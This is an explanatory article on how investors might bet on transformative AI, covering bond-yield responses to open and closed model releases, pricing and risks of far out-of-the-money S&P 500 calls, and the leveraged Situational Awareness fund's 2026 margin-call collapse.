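All the labs in the main sample keep the weights of their flagship models secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the exercise with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from labs such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The sample had 24 closed releases and 23 open ones. Thirty-year yields had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points by 15 trading days after a closed release, and had risen by 11 to 15 by the same point after an open one. The average effect across all 47 releases was about zero.

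Björkegren's comparison seriously challenges the idea that AI progress as such lowers yields, because the two kinds of model use much the same technology. The kind of licence explained the response better than a model's performance, its distance from the frontier or, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. Whether Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier or later made no clear difference, which is hard to reconcile with the split Andrews and Farboodi found.

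The evidence for a rise in yields after open releases is weaker than the evidence for the other half of the result. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the fall was less statistically significant.

If open and closed models do affect bond yields differently, the distribution of AI's gains may explain why. Profits from a closed model go first to the developer and its shareholders. An open model lets many firms build on the technology, and Björkegren suggests they may borrow and invest more as a result, which would push rates up. On this view, a bettor who expects open models to catch up has a better case for shorting bonds than one who expects a few closed labs to extend their lead.

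### Why good news might lower yields

The basic formula treats the economy as one household that gets the average share of growth, but actual bondholders may not get that share. In the earlier example, growth of 2% a year gave a real rate of 3%. If bondholders expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the same formula gives a real rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

The interest rate falls just as far if these households only fear losing their jobs to AI. Suppose they still expect 2% growth, but see a 3% chance each year that AI will take their jobs and halve their consumption. With γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to them if that happens, so saving becomes about 3% more attractive and the rate again falls from 3% to roughly zero.

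*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) builds a full model around unequal households like these. Workers without access to risky assets save more in safe ones as AI threatens their wages, while the gains go to people who own shares. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly.

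Maresca (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in the earlier model, where households race for a share of automated labour. Every household can buy capital, which earns ordinary returns and also gives its owner a claim on that labour. Anyone who lends money instead gives up that claim, and so wants a much higher interest rate. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone saves more and nobody gains an advantage. It advises effective altruists to consider hedging against high rates if short timelines become widely accepted.

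The two models differ mainly in what workers worried about AI can do with their savings. If they can buy a stake in AI, they compete for it, and bonds have to yield more to attract buyers. If they can't or won't, they buy bonds, which pushes yields down. Many households own few shares or none, which for now favours the newer model, in which yields fall. But a boom in AI shares might lead more households to buy them, and a government that taxed AI profits and sent the money to workers would give them less reason to hoard safe assets.

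### Government finances

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) looks at how growth affects the government as a borrower. US tax revenue depends heavily on growth, but much government spending does not. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so the government has more money to repay its debts and investors may accept lower yields.

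By one estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, which stood at $32.1 trillion. The estimate assumes that real interest rates rise one-for-one with growth in the long run. If rates didn't change, the gain would be $2.5 trillion.

The post gives inconsistent figures for the resulting fall in yields, about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. An unstated change in the assumed duration of the debt may explain the difference. A gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4% of the debt, which corresponds to a fall of 101 basis points if the duration is four years and 70 if it is just under six. The post also puts the elasticity of revenue at both 1.07 and 1.53. At 1.07, revenue grows only slightly faster than the economy and the improvement comes mostly from spending that lags behind, whereas at 1.53 tax revenue accounts for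 much more of the improvement.

Even so, the fiscal account requires much smaller changes in belief than the basic formula does. Ten-year yields fell by 9 basis points around the 17 releases in the older sample. If yields fall by 70 to 101 basis points for each 0.1 percentage point of expected growth, a typical release would have raised expected growth by only about 0.01 percentage points. Thirty such releases would have added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, an ordinary amount of optimism about a new technology.

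Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default moved little. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the insurance doesn't cover inflation, which can erode the value of debt without a default. A larger problem is that most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's earnings. AI that raises wages would increase that revenue, but AI that replaces workers might drastically reduce it unless Congress taxed capital more heavily. Kung and his co-authors add that Congress may give away any windfall, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

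### A glut of savings

A third explanation starts with the rich, who save a larger share of their income than other people. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models AI as capital that can do workers' tasks. As companies install more of it, a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, who save much of it. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

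R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is the wealth of capital owners and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 3% and θW is 0.5, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then quadruples, θW rises to 2 and the rate falls to 1%. Unlike in Maresca's newer model, workers need not suffer, and their wages are higher at the end.

The economy must first build all that capital, which takes resources. In the July 2026 revision, investors overestimate the returns on AI and invest heavily in it, which pushes the interest rate up during the boom. If they lose confidence too early, the economy returns to where it began. If enough capital is already in place, share prices can fall without reversing the transition, and interest rates end up lower than before. The February version also put the large fall in rates late in the transition, and described the model as a possibility argument. The model's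 numbers are illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

Yields on long bonds can fall as soon as investors expect a boom followed by lower rates. Suppose they expect one-year rates to be two points higher during a five-year boom and one point lower for the following 25 years. The average over 30 years is then half a point lower, so a 30-year zero-coupon bond gains about 15% at once, and anyone short the bond loses that amount. The short seller earns higher short-term rates during the boom, but these only keep pace with the bond's rising price and don't recover the initial loss, whereas a bet on high short-term rates would have made money.

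### Holding a short position until growth arrives

The event study does not show which explanation is right, and whether a short position ever pays depends on the answer. If yields fell because investors wrongly stopped expecting rapid growth, they will rise when it arrives. The fiscal effect would also be outweighed in an explosion of growth. Compensation for inflation or the government's finances can account for only a few percentage points of a Treasury yield, so removing all of it would offset only a small part of the 28-point rise in real rates that the basic formula gives for growth of 30% a year.

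In Maresca's newer model, growth reaches 11% but the safe rate stays near zero for as long as workers remain shut out of the gains, so waiting for yields to rise would be pointless. An investor who borrowed cheaply to buy shares would profit under the same conditions. Nicholas Decker's argument on Marginal Revolution also implies low rates, but for a different reason. If AI makes goods better at the same price, a future dollar buys more satisfaction, so people have reason to save more even as they grow richer.

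Release dates are also a poor guide to the effect of borrowing, because companies sell bonds to pay for data centres all year round. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect this borrowing to be large and persistent and to add to the supply of long-term debt. That could raise yields over several years even if every new model briefly lowers them. MSCI is more doubtful in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), because investors have begun to demand a larger premium on many of these bonds, which are therefore becoming less close substitutes for Treasuries.

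Professional investors disagree about whether AI will first raise or lower the neutral real rate, the rate at which the economy is in balance. A Reuters columnist reports a growing consensus that AI investment and faster growth will push it up. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, thinks AI may lower it in the medium term, as anxious households save more and the fiscal outlook improves, even if growth is faster in the long run.

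PIMCO's sequence is dangerous for a short seller. On the short position of $100,000 in a 30-year zero-coupon bond yielding 5%, backed by a $50,000 deposit, a ten-basis-point fall in the yield costs about $2,900, and a fall of 1.4 percentage points uses up the deposit. Fourteen typical releases would produce that larger fall, and 2025 alone had 16 release dates. Short sellers avoided this loss because other forces pushed yields up during those years, but a bettor can't count on that happening again.

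Suppose good news about AI gradually lowers the yield to 4% over three years, after which growth takes off and the yield jumps to 8%. Just before the jump, the bond costs $149,900. Even after earning 3.5% a year on the sale proceeds, the short seller is down about $39,000 and has $11,000 of the deposit left. A broker that required collateral worth 30% of the bond's price, a common minimum, would want $45,000. The short seller would then have to add $34,000 or close the position at a loss shortly before the forecast came true. Adding the money would let them hold on and finish about $57,000 ahead.

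The jump might also be smaller than expected, because the Federal Reserve could buy bonds in a sell-off and hold yields down. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, urges the Fed to commit to staying out of the bond market except in narrowly defined circumstances. Until it does, short sellers have to allow for such purchases.

A put option on a bond fund might expire during the three years when yields were falling. A fixed-rate mortgage works better if yields fall before they rise, because a borrower who refinances while yields are low keeps the lower rate afterward.

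## Buying far out-of-the-money calls on stock indexes

The buyer of a call option can lose no more than its price, whereas a short seller who is right about AI can still run out of collateral while waiting. *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*, which a user called lc posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, recommends calls that expire in two or three years and have strikes 30 or 40% above the market. In the comments, lc listed purchases of calls on four funds, which track the S&P 500 index of large US companies (SPY), the Nasdaq-100 (QQQ), nearly the whole US market (VTI) and semiconductor companies (SMH). The SPY calls had about three years to run and a strike of 750, equivalent to about 7,500 on the index.

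In January 2025, with the S&P 500 near 6,100, Sapphire's *Tail SP 500 Call Options* (2025) proposed buying calls with strikes of 10,000, 11,000 or 12,000, expiring at the end of 2028, 2029 or 2030. Raising the strike by 1,000 points roughly halved the price, as did choosing an expiry one year earlier. Sapphire calculated that if the index reached 14,000 by the end of 2028, the 12,000 calls expiring then would return about 100 times their cost, and the 10,000 calls about 55 times.

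### Pricing a call with the Black-Scholes formula

The standard formula for the price C of such a call is

C = S × e^(−qT) × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂),

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r − q + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

S is the index today, K the strike, T the number of years to expiry, r the interest rate on safe lending and q the dividend yield. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the index's yearly return. N(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. N(d₂) is the probability that the index finishes above the strike, assuming it grows on average by r − q a year. The first term is today's value of what the buyer receives when the index finishes above the strike, and the second is today's value of the strike the buyer pays in those cases.

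For the December 2029 call with a strike of 10,000, S was 6,100 and T was 4.9. Assume an interest rate of 4.3% and a dividend yield of 1.3%, roughly the rates at the time. With σ at 15%, d₁ is −0.88 and d₂ is −1.21, so

C = 5,724 × 0.1895 − 8,100 × 0.1128 ≈ $171.

Traders can look up or closely estimate every input except σ, so they solve the formula for the σ that gives the market price. This σ is called the implied volatility. In the thread under *Tail SP 500 Call Options*, a commenter with an options background did this for one call and got 14.9%, then estimated what the call would be worth if implied volatility rose. The formula gives nearly the same values as the commenter's estimates.

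| Implied volatility | Black-Scholes value | Commenter's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $171 | about $170 |
| 20% | $367 | $370 |
| 25% | $595 | $600 |

These are prices per unit of the index. A standard contract covers 100 units, so one contract at $170 costs $17,000.

The table shows one way the buyer can profit. If traders decide that the index could move more than they had thought, and σ rises from 15% to 25%, the call more than triples in value even if the index stays the same. The buyer has to sell before expiry to keep this gain, because at expiry the call is worth only the amount by which the index exceeds the strike. The buyer can also hold the call to expiry, and profits if the index finishes above 10,170, which is the strike plus the call's cost. If the index is at 14,000 in December 2029, the call pays $4,000, or 23.5 times its cost.

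### What the sellers assume

A commenter in Sapphire's thread said that the seller of these calls probably expects the next few years to resemble the last century, in which such calls nearly always expired worthless. The commenter calculated that the price of the December 2028 call at 12,000 implied a 1.81% chance that the index would finish above the strike. In Sapphire's data, which begin in 1927, the index doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods.

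This comparison makes the calls look cheaper than they are. The 4.3% is four periods out of 93, and neighbouring periods share three of their four years. The 1.81% is N(d₂), which assumes that shares earn no more on average than safe lending. If investors expect shares to earn three percentage points a year more, the same price is consistent with a chance of about 4.6%, slightly above the historical frequency. Buyers might still make money on average even if AI doesn't raise returns, but that would be the ordinary reward for taking concentrated stock-market risk. The argument that the calls are mispriced therefore has to depend on AI making future returns differ from the historical record.

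lc and Sapphire both preferred indexes to individual AI companies because traders already expect those companies' shares to move a lot. With Nvidia at $147, a two-year call with a strike of $300 cost about $14, which corresponds to an implied volatility of around 50%. If Nvidia tripled, the call would pay only ten times its cost. An index is normally much calmer than its members because their separate ups and downs partly cancel out. If AI raised profits across the economy, many companies would rise together, and it is this possibility that lc thinks options dealers neglect.

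Calls on Nvidia and calls on the S&P 500 also pay off under different conditions. As one commenter noted, Nvidia's stock can soar as long as AI companies are still doing well, whether or not AI transforms anything. The S&P 500 doubles only if AI is useful across the economy, companies adopt it within a few years, and the resulting upheaval doesn't cancel the gains. Buyers who expect AI to enrich mainly technology companies would do better with calls on a semiconductor or Nasdaq fund, even at a higher price.

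Long-dated options may also be cheap because banks sell them to hedge, regardless of anyone's forecast. Banks sell investors structured notes, some of which pay a high income in exchange for exposure to a fall in share prices. The buyers of these notes have in effect sold options to the bank, which then sells similar options to reduce its own risk. According to CFi.CN's *对冲基金押注AI长期波动加码远期期权* (2026), a Chinese market report on hedge funds' options trades, the resulting oversupply usually holds down long-dated implied volatility.

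### $100,000 in the four scenarios

At $170 each, $100,000 buys calls on 588 units of the index, ignoring that each contract covers 100 units. The table assumes a path for the index in each scenario and, unless noted otherwise, that the buyer holds the calls until December 2029.

| Scenario | Assumed path of the S&P 500 from 6,100 | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transition | Rises to 14,000 | $2.35 million |
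| Crash first, fast recovery | Falls 30% in two years, then rises to 12,000 | $1.18 million |
| Crash first, slow recovery | Falls 30% in two years, then rises to 9,000 | $0 |
| Breakdown | Markets close or the proceeds become useless | $0, unless the buyer sold in time |
| Slow progress | Rises 7% a year to about 8,500 | $0 |

The fast-transition figure is sensitive to how far the index rises. The calls pay $588,000 if the index ends at 11,000, but nothing if it ends at 9,900, a rise of 62%. Assuming the calls pay only if AI arrives early, a bettor who expects the index to reach 14,000 in that case breaks even if the probability of early AI is 4.3%, while one who expects 11,000 needs a probability of 17%.

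In a crash, the calls would lose most of their market value. If the index were down 30% after two years and implied volatility were 20%, each call would be worth about $9 and the whole position about $5,000. The buyer could wait for a recovery without facing a margin call, but the index would have to more than double in under three years for the calls to pay out.

In breakdown, the clearing house that guarantees exchange-traded options may no longer function.

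This strategy becomes expensive if AI progress is slow, because the buyer has to keep replacing expired calls. If the buyer spends another $100,000 when the first calls expire, the two purchases cover almost ten years and cost $200,000. Invested at 7% a year instead, the same money would have grown to about $337,000. Covering that period with two-year calls, at $100,000 each time, would take five purchases and cost $500,000. The calls also lose value well before they expire. If the index and implied volatility don't change, the $171 call is worth about $99 after one year. Even if the index rises by 7%, the call falls to about $163.

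Some buyers therefore sell and replace their calls before they expire. One of lc's readers considered replacing them every six months, in case a sudden crash wiped out their value just when it was time to sell. Another suggested replacing them less often and holding calls with different expiry dates, so that the buyer replaces only half the position at a time.

For anyone willing to risk losing the entire stake, the remaining decision is its size. The Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, gives a fraction of

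f = (p × k − 1) / (k − 1).

With k = 23.5 and a 10% chance of winning, f is 6%. A commenter told Sapphire that the rule doesn't suit a one-time bet, and Sapphire replied that "Kelly always applies". The formula does work for a single bet, but only for someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth. The bettor also has to supply p, and if p is 4%, the best stake is zero.

Another reader proposed covering the cost of the calls by selling one call with a lower strike and using the money to buy several with a higher one. Suppose a December 2029 call at 8,000 sells for $580, and three at 10,000 cost $513. The trader keeps $67 even if the market crashes, and makes about $6,070 if the index finishes at 14,000. But if it finishes at exactly 10,000, the trader owes $2,000 on the call sold and receives nothing on the others, a loss of $1,933. This could happen if shares have a good decade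 without transformative AI. The trader also has to post collateral, which gives up the main advantage of buying calls.

### Spreads and taxes

Few people trade these contracts. ChartExchange's *SPX Dec 21 2029 8000.00 Put* records trades in one S&P 500 option expiring in December 2029 on only six days in the first four months of 2025. Dealers may have to hold such a contract for a long time, so they protect themselves by setting the price at which they sell (the ask) well above the price at which they buy (the bid). If the bid is $153 and the ask is $187, a buyer who pays the ask and immediately sells at the bid loses 18%. The experienced commenter in Sapphire's thread advised against ever paying the ask. Another commenter said that dealers often accept an offer near the midpoint between bid and ask within seconds, and recommended starting low and raising the offer gradually.

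US tax rules make index options awkward to hold for years. According to Sapphire, owners of S&P 500 index options pay tax each year on unrealized gains, as if they had sold on December 31. The rules treat 60% of the gain as long-term and 40% as short-term, however long the owner has held the option. If the $100,000 position rises to $350,000 by the end of a year, the tax on the $250,000 gain is $67,000 at the top federal rates of 20% and 37%. An owner without spare cash has to sell about a fifth of the calls to pay it, and so gains less if the index later rises sharply. Sapphire planned to move to Puerto Rico if the gains were very large.

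Options on SPY avoid the yearly tax, and each contract is only a tenth as large. In January 2025, the latest expiration was the end of 2027 and the highest strike was 900, equivalent to about 9,000 on the index. A call with that expiration and strike cost about $6.60 and would return 15 times that if the index reached 10,000. *Expiration Calendar 2026 Options*, from Cboe, the exchange that runs the index options, now includes fund options expiring in 2029.

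### Whether transformative AI would raise share prices

The calls pay off only if the index rises, and several commenters doubted that it would. One quoted an appendix to the bond proposal, in which Chow and colleagues point out that a share's price is the discounted value of future profits. Advanced AI may raise those profits, but it may also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them.

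A simple valuation formula shows how the two effects can cancel. If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a rate g forever, and investors discount them at a rate R, its shares are worth next year's payout divided by R − g. Using the earlier formula for the interest rate without extinction risk, R = ρ + γg, and assuming that payouts grow as fast as consumption,

R − g = ρ + (γ − 1)g.

With ρ = 1% and γ = 1, this is 1% at any growth rate, so news of faster growth leaves the price at 100 times next year's payout. With γ = 2, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year cuts the price from 33 times next year's payout to about three times. Extinction risk raises R, which lowers the price further.

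Growth of 30% won't last forever, and profits could outpace consumption if AI shifts income from workers to owners. Over a few years, higher payouts could also make up for a lower valuation, but they would have to rise quickly. If payouts grew by 30% a year for four years while investors halved the multiple they would pay, the S&P 500 would go from 6,100 to about 8,700, and the 10,000 call would expire worthless despite explosive economic growth.

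Lower interest rates wouldn't guarantee higher share prices either. In Maresca's newer model, the extra return investors demand on shares rises by more than the safe rate falls.

Higher interest rates help the owner of a call in one respect, because the strike is a payment due years later. If the rate in the example rises by three percentage points and the index doesn't move, the $171 call is worth about $350. The index could then fall by about 11% before the owner was worse off, which gives some protection against a modest fall in share prices but not against a collapse in valuations.

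Listed companies may also fail to capture the gains. One of lc's readers gave the example of the software company Oracle, which would lose business if AI could easily move its customers to free software. More generally, AI might erode profit margins by making it easy to compete with established firms. The gains would then go to consumers through lower prices, or to workers through higher wages where people remained scarce. Even if some companies do extremely well, the index may not rise much. If companies that make up 10% of it rise tenfold in value and the rest lose half their value, the index gains only 45%.

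The leading private AI labs pose a similar problem, since an index excludes them until they list. lc replied that VTI adds companies as they go public, and another reader pointed out that listed companies own parts of the labs. Both points make the problem smaller, but if a company joins an index after most of its growth, people who already own calls on that index gain little from that growth.

A two-year call is a bet that investors will become much more optimistic within two years, regardless of when AI arrives. It can therefore pay off before AI arrives, but a buyer who correctly predicts the arrival date can still lose everything they spent on the calls. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and investors notice only then, calls that expired in December 2029 are worth nothing. If investors had already priced in the boom before the calls went on sale, its arrival might not move the index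 much.

The calls can pay out without transformative AI. If the index grew by 15% a year for 4.9 years, it would reach about 12,100, so part of the price of the 10,000 call reflects the chance of an ordinary long boom. High inflation could also push the index above the strike, which is fixed in dollars, while reducing what the winnings can buy. lc wished for a contract that paid out only if the market doubled in a single year.

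### The calls in late 2026

The S&P 500 fell 3.7% on November 20, 2026. AI shares had driven both the year's earlier gains and the slide, according to the Associated Press's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). By December 4, the index had recovered to 7,297 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026), about 20% above its level when Sapphire wrote.

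Traders had also raised their estimates of future volatility. Options Analysis Suite's *S&P 500 Index (SPX) Options Chain* (2026) puts implied volatility at 19.5% for December 2029 options with strikes near the current index level, based on closing prices from November 20. Calls with much higher strikes usually have lower implied volatilities. In lc's thread, for instance, a reader compared asking prices for QQQ calls with a simulator's values. The call with a strike just above the market cost 20% more than the simulator's value, and the one with a strike 50% above the market cost 12% less.

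With the index at 7,297, an interest rate of 4.9% and a dividend yield of 1.2%, the formula values the December 2029 call with a strike of 10,000 at about $256 if implied volatility is still 15%, and $448 if it has risen to 19.5%. An investment of $100,000 in these calls in January 2025 would therefore be worth roughly $150,000 to $264,000 before tax, compared with about $120,000 plus dividends in an index fund. At the upper end, most of the gain comes from the rise in implied volatility.

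The same rise in the index has added less to the value of calls further out of the money. Sapphire's figures imply a price of about $20 for the December 2028 call with a strike of 12,000. At a volatility of 15%, it would now be worth about $17, because the passage of almost two years has reduced its value slightly more than the higher index has increased it.

lc's options got off to a quick start. By the time of the post, they had doubled in value since January 2024, partly thanks to announcements by the Federal Reserve, and a note added about 18 months later judges the idea to have been basically right. But on December 4, 2026, with expiry close, the S&P 500 was still below the equivalent of the SPY strike, despite having risen by nearly 40% since the spring of 2024. Whether those calls made money depended on whether their owner had sold them earlier.

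Bloomberg's *Trader Bets $21 Million on a 30% S&P 500 Rally* (2025) describes a much larger buyer, who paid $20.9 million in October 2025 for calls with a strike of 9,000 expiring in December 2026. The index was then around 6,900. On December 4, 2026, it still had to rise another 23% within weeks for the calls to pay anything at expiry.

New buyers face higher prices. Contracts now run to December 2031, and a strike of 12,000 is 64% above the index, as a strike of 10,000 was in January 2025. At volatilities of 15 to 18.9%, the formula gives a price of about $264 to $462, or 3.6 to 6.3% of the index, compared with 2.8% for the original call. If the index rose by the same proportion as in the fast-transition example, the new call would pay 10 to 18 times its cost instead of 23.5 times. The break-even probability would rise from 4.3% to between 5.6 and 9.7%.

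## Borrowing to bet on AI: the Situational Awareness fund

Borrowing to buy shares magnifies an investor's gains, as a call option does, and the investor pays interest instead of a large premium. But the investor can lose more than the stake, and the lender can force the investor to sell early. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, borrowed heavily to bet on transformative AI arriving soon. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026, lost about two-thirds of its value in July, and sold most of its listed shares to repay its banks.

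OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. That year he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, which forecast artificial general intelligence by about 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought Aschenbrenner had made a good case that the world was nowhere near "pricing in" what was coming. Aschenbrenner then started a fund to profit from this mispricing. He raised about $225 million from backers including the founders of the payments company Stripe and the trading firm Jane Street, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

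In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Aschenbrenner described AI as an industrial process. Each new generation of models needs a much larger cluster of chips, then new power plants, and soon new chip factories. If electricity, memory chips and data centres are in short supply, the companies that own or make them can charge high prices whichever lab builds the best model.

The fund's purchases followed this reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. By the end of June, more than half of its disclosed US shares were in two memory chip makers, SanDisk ($5.7 billion) and Micron ($5.6 billion). It also shorted software companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Intuit, because Aschenbrenner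 expected AI to destroy much of their business.

### How much the fund had borrowed

The fund borrowed about $3 for every $1 of its own, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. That is a leverage of four. Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) puts the borrowing at $3 to $4 for every $1, or a leverage of four to five.

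The size of the loss suggests that leverage across the whole fund was lower than the reported ratio. If its longs fell by 30% and its shorts rose by 30%, a 67% loss implies positions worth only about 2.2 times its capital. At a leverage of four, the fund would have lost 120% of its capital. Perhaps the reported ratio applied only to its listed shares, which were about two-thirds of its assets, and the fund reduced its positions as prices fell.

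Reports also differ on the fund's size before the crash. Several put the peak at $45 billion, while the Financial Times put it at more than $20 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The higher figure has better support. A 67% loss on $45 billion is about $30 billion, which matches the Journal's estimate of the loss and leaves the $15 billion it says remained. The same percentage loss on $20 billion would have left less than $7 billion, but the lowest estimate of what remained is $10 billion.

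The fund probably had four lenders: Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The Journal named all four, and regulatory filings list the same banks, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026). Early reports named three banks in connection with the sale of the fund's positions. Barclays and Jefferies declined to lend.

### July 2026

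In mid-July, cheaper open-source models from China unsettled investors, who were already worried about how much companies were spending on AI infrastructure. SanDisk fell 47% over the month, Bloom Energy 31% and Micron 29%. Most of the fund's long positions fell by more than 30% within two weeks, according to The Free Press, and the software shares it had shorted rose by a similar amount.

As the fund's losses grew, the banks issued margin calls. The fund sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further and led to more margin calls. Aschenbrenner later compared this to a bank run.

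Other traders worked out what was happening. Prime brokers, the bank departments that lend to hedge funds, send clients regular reports on what hedge funds as a group are doing. In July these reports showed leverage in technology shares falling, so a large investor was probably in trouble. Traders could find the fund's main holdings in public filings, and some shorted them because they expected the fund would have to sell. In the four days from July 24, shares in Nebius, Bloom Energy, SanDisk and Core Scientific fell 9% to 24%, while those of three software companies the fund had shorted rose.

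On July 24, Aschenbrenner told his investors that this was one of the best times to buy since early 2025 and invited them to add money on August 1. Four days later, an executive at Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm, contacted the fund. On July 29, the fund sought buyers for part of its stake in the AI lab Anthropic. In the early hours of July 30, Citadel beat a rival bidder, Millennium Management, and agreed to buy most of the listed portfolio at about 10% below market prices. The two sides signed about 20 minutes before US markets opened.

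Some of the shares jumped the next day. *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"* (Bawa, 2026) cites a letter in which Griffin reported that Citadel had got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks. The shares Citadel sold kept rising.

The fund's reported returns for 2026 are consistent with one another. An investor who had $100 in the fund on January 1 had $539 at the end of June. The 67% loss in July reduced this to $178, which roughly matches Aschenbrenner's statement that the fund was still up 80% for the year. A slight recovery in August and September reduced the third-quarter loss to 65% and left the investor with $189. This closely matches the 88.5% gain for the year through September reported in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. An investor who joined on July 1 had $35 left of every $100 at the end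 of September.

### The fund since the sale

Within days, the fund made a new $400 million bet on a chip start-up, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In August the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed the four banks that had lent to the fund, according to *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026). The regulator wanted records of the fund's trades and of its communications with the lenders. It had not accused the fund of wrongdoing, and *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) notes that such an inquiry can end without enforcement.

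The fund resumed trading listed shares in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists the fund's disclosed positions as of September 30. They included more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and call options on Nebius, SanDisk and Bloom Energy. In October, SharonAI fell 58% and Nebius 35%. The fund may have sold some of these holdings before they fell, and its reported return for the year does not include October.

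On November 24, Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages in which he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, but expected to short again one day and perhaps to borrow again at lower levels. He was also looking for a chief risk officer. He wrote that the fund would accept volatility but would never again risk its existence, "even if we are totally wrong". A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that he was already discussing new loans with banks.

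The letter is as aggressive about AI as the original essay. Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) reports that he also expects more than 400 companies in the S&P 500 to be left with little value. If he is right, anyone holding calls on the index depends on fewer than 100 companies to lift it above the strike. According to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), he concedes that he assumed the curve behind one of his central forecasts, the automation of Anthropic's research, rather than fitting it to data. Elon Musk commented that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence, but that timing matters enormously for an investor on such a volatile path. On December 2, The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presented the letter as a summary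 of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have drifted apart.

### The arithmetic of a margin call

When a portfolio falls by a fraction d, an investor with leverage L loses L × d of their capital. At a leverage of four, a 17% fall wipes out 68% of the capital, and a 25% fall wipes out all of it.

Because leverage rises as prices fall, an investor who wants to keep it steady has to sell during the decline. Suppose an investor with $100,000 borrows $300,000 and buys $400,000 of shares. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $360,000 and the investor's capital is $60,000, so leverage has risen from four to six. To bring it back to four, the investor has to sell $120,000 of shares, a third of the portfolio. If the shares then recover, the investor gains on only the two-thirds that remain.

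Leverage also multiplies the loss from a discount on a forced sale. If the same investor sells all $360,000 of shares at 10% below market, the sale brings in $324,000. Repaying the $300,000 debt leaves $24,000, so the discount has taken 60% of the investor's remaining $60,000 of capital.

The table shows what would be left of $100,000 at three stages of the crash-first scenario, in which AI-related prices fall by half. The calculation leaves out interest and any intervention by the lender.

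| Leverage | Shares bought | After a 17% fall | After a 25% fall | After a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $83,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $66,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $32,000 | $0 | −$100,000 |

Suppose the shares then rise to three times their original price. The investor who didn't borrow has $300,000.

The others will have had to sell as the shares fell. At a leverage of two, a lender that requires capital worth 30% of the portfolio intervenes after a fall of about 29%, when the investor has $42,900 left. If the investor sells everything and immediately reinvests this money in the same shares without borrowing, it grows to $180,000.

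An investor with leverage of four needs a more lenient bank. If the bank requires capital of 15%, it steps in after a fall of only 12%. Selling at a 10% discount, as Situational Awareness did, would then leave the investor $17,600, which would grow to $60,000. All three investors were right about AI, but those who borrowed more ended up with less money.

### How much leverage is too much

The Kelly criterion, which gave the best stake for a single bet on call options, also has a version for leverage. Let μ be the average yearly return on the shares, σ their volatility and r the interest rate at which the investor borrows. For each dollar of capital, an investor who keeps leverage at L earns μ on L dollars of shares and pays r on L − 1 dollars of debt. The average return is therefore r + L(μ − r).

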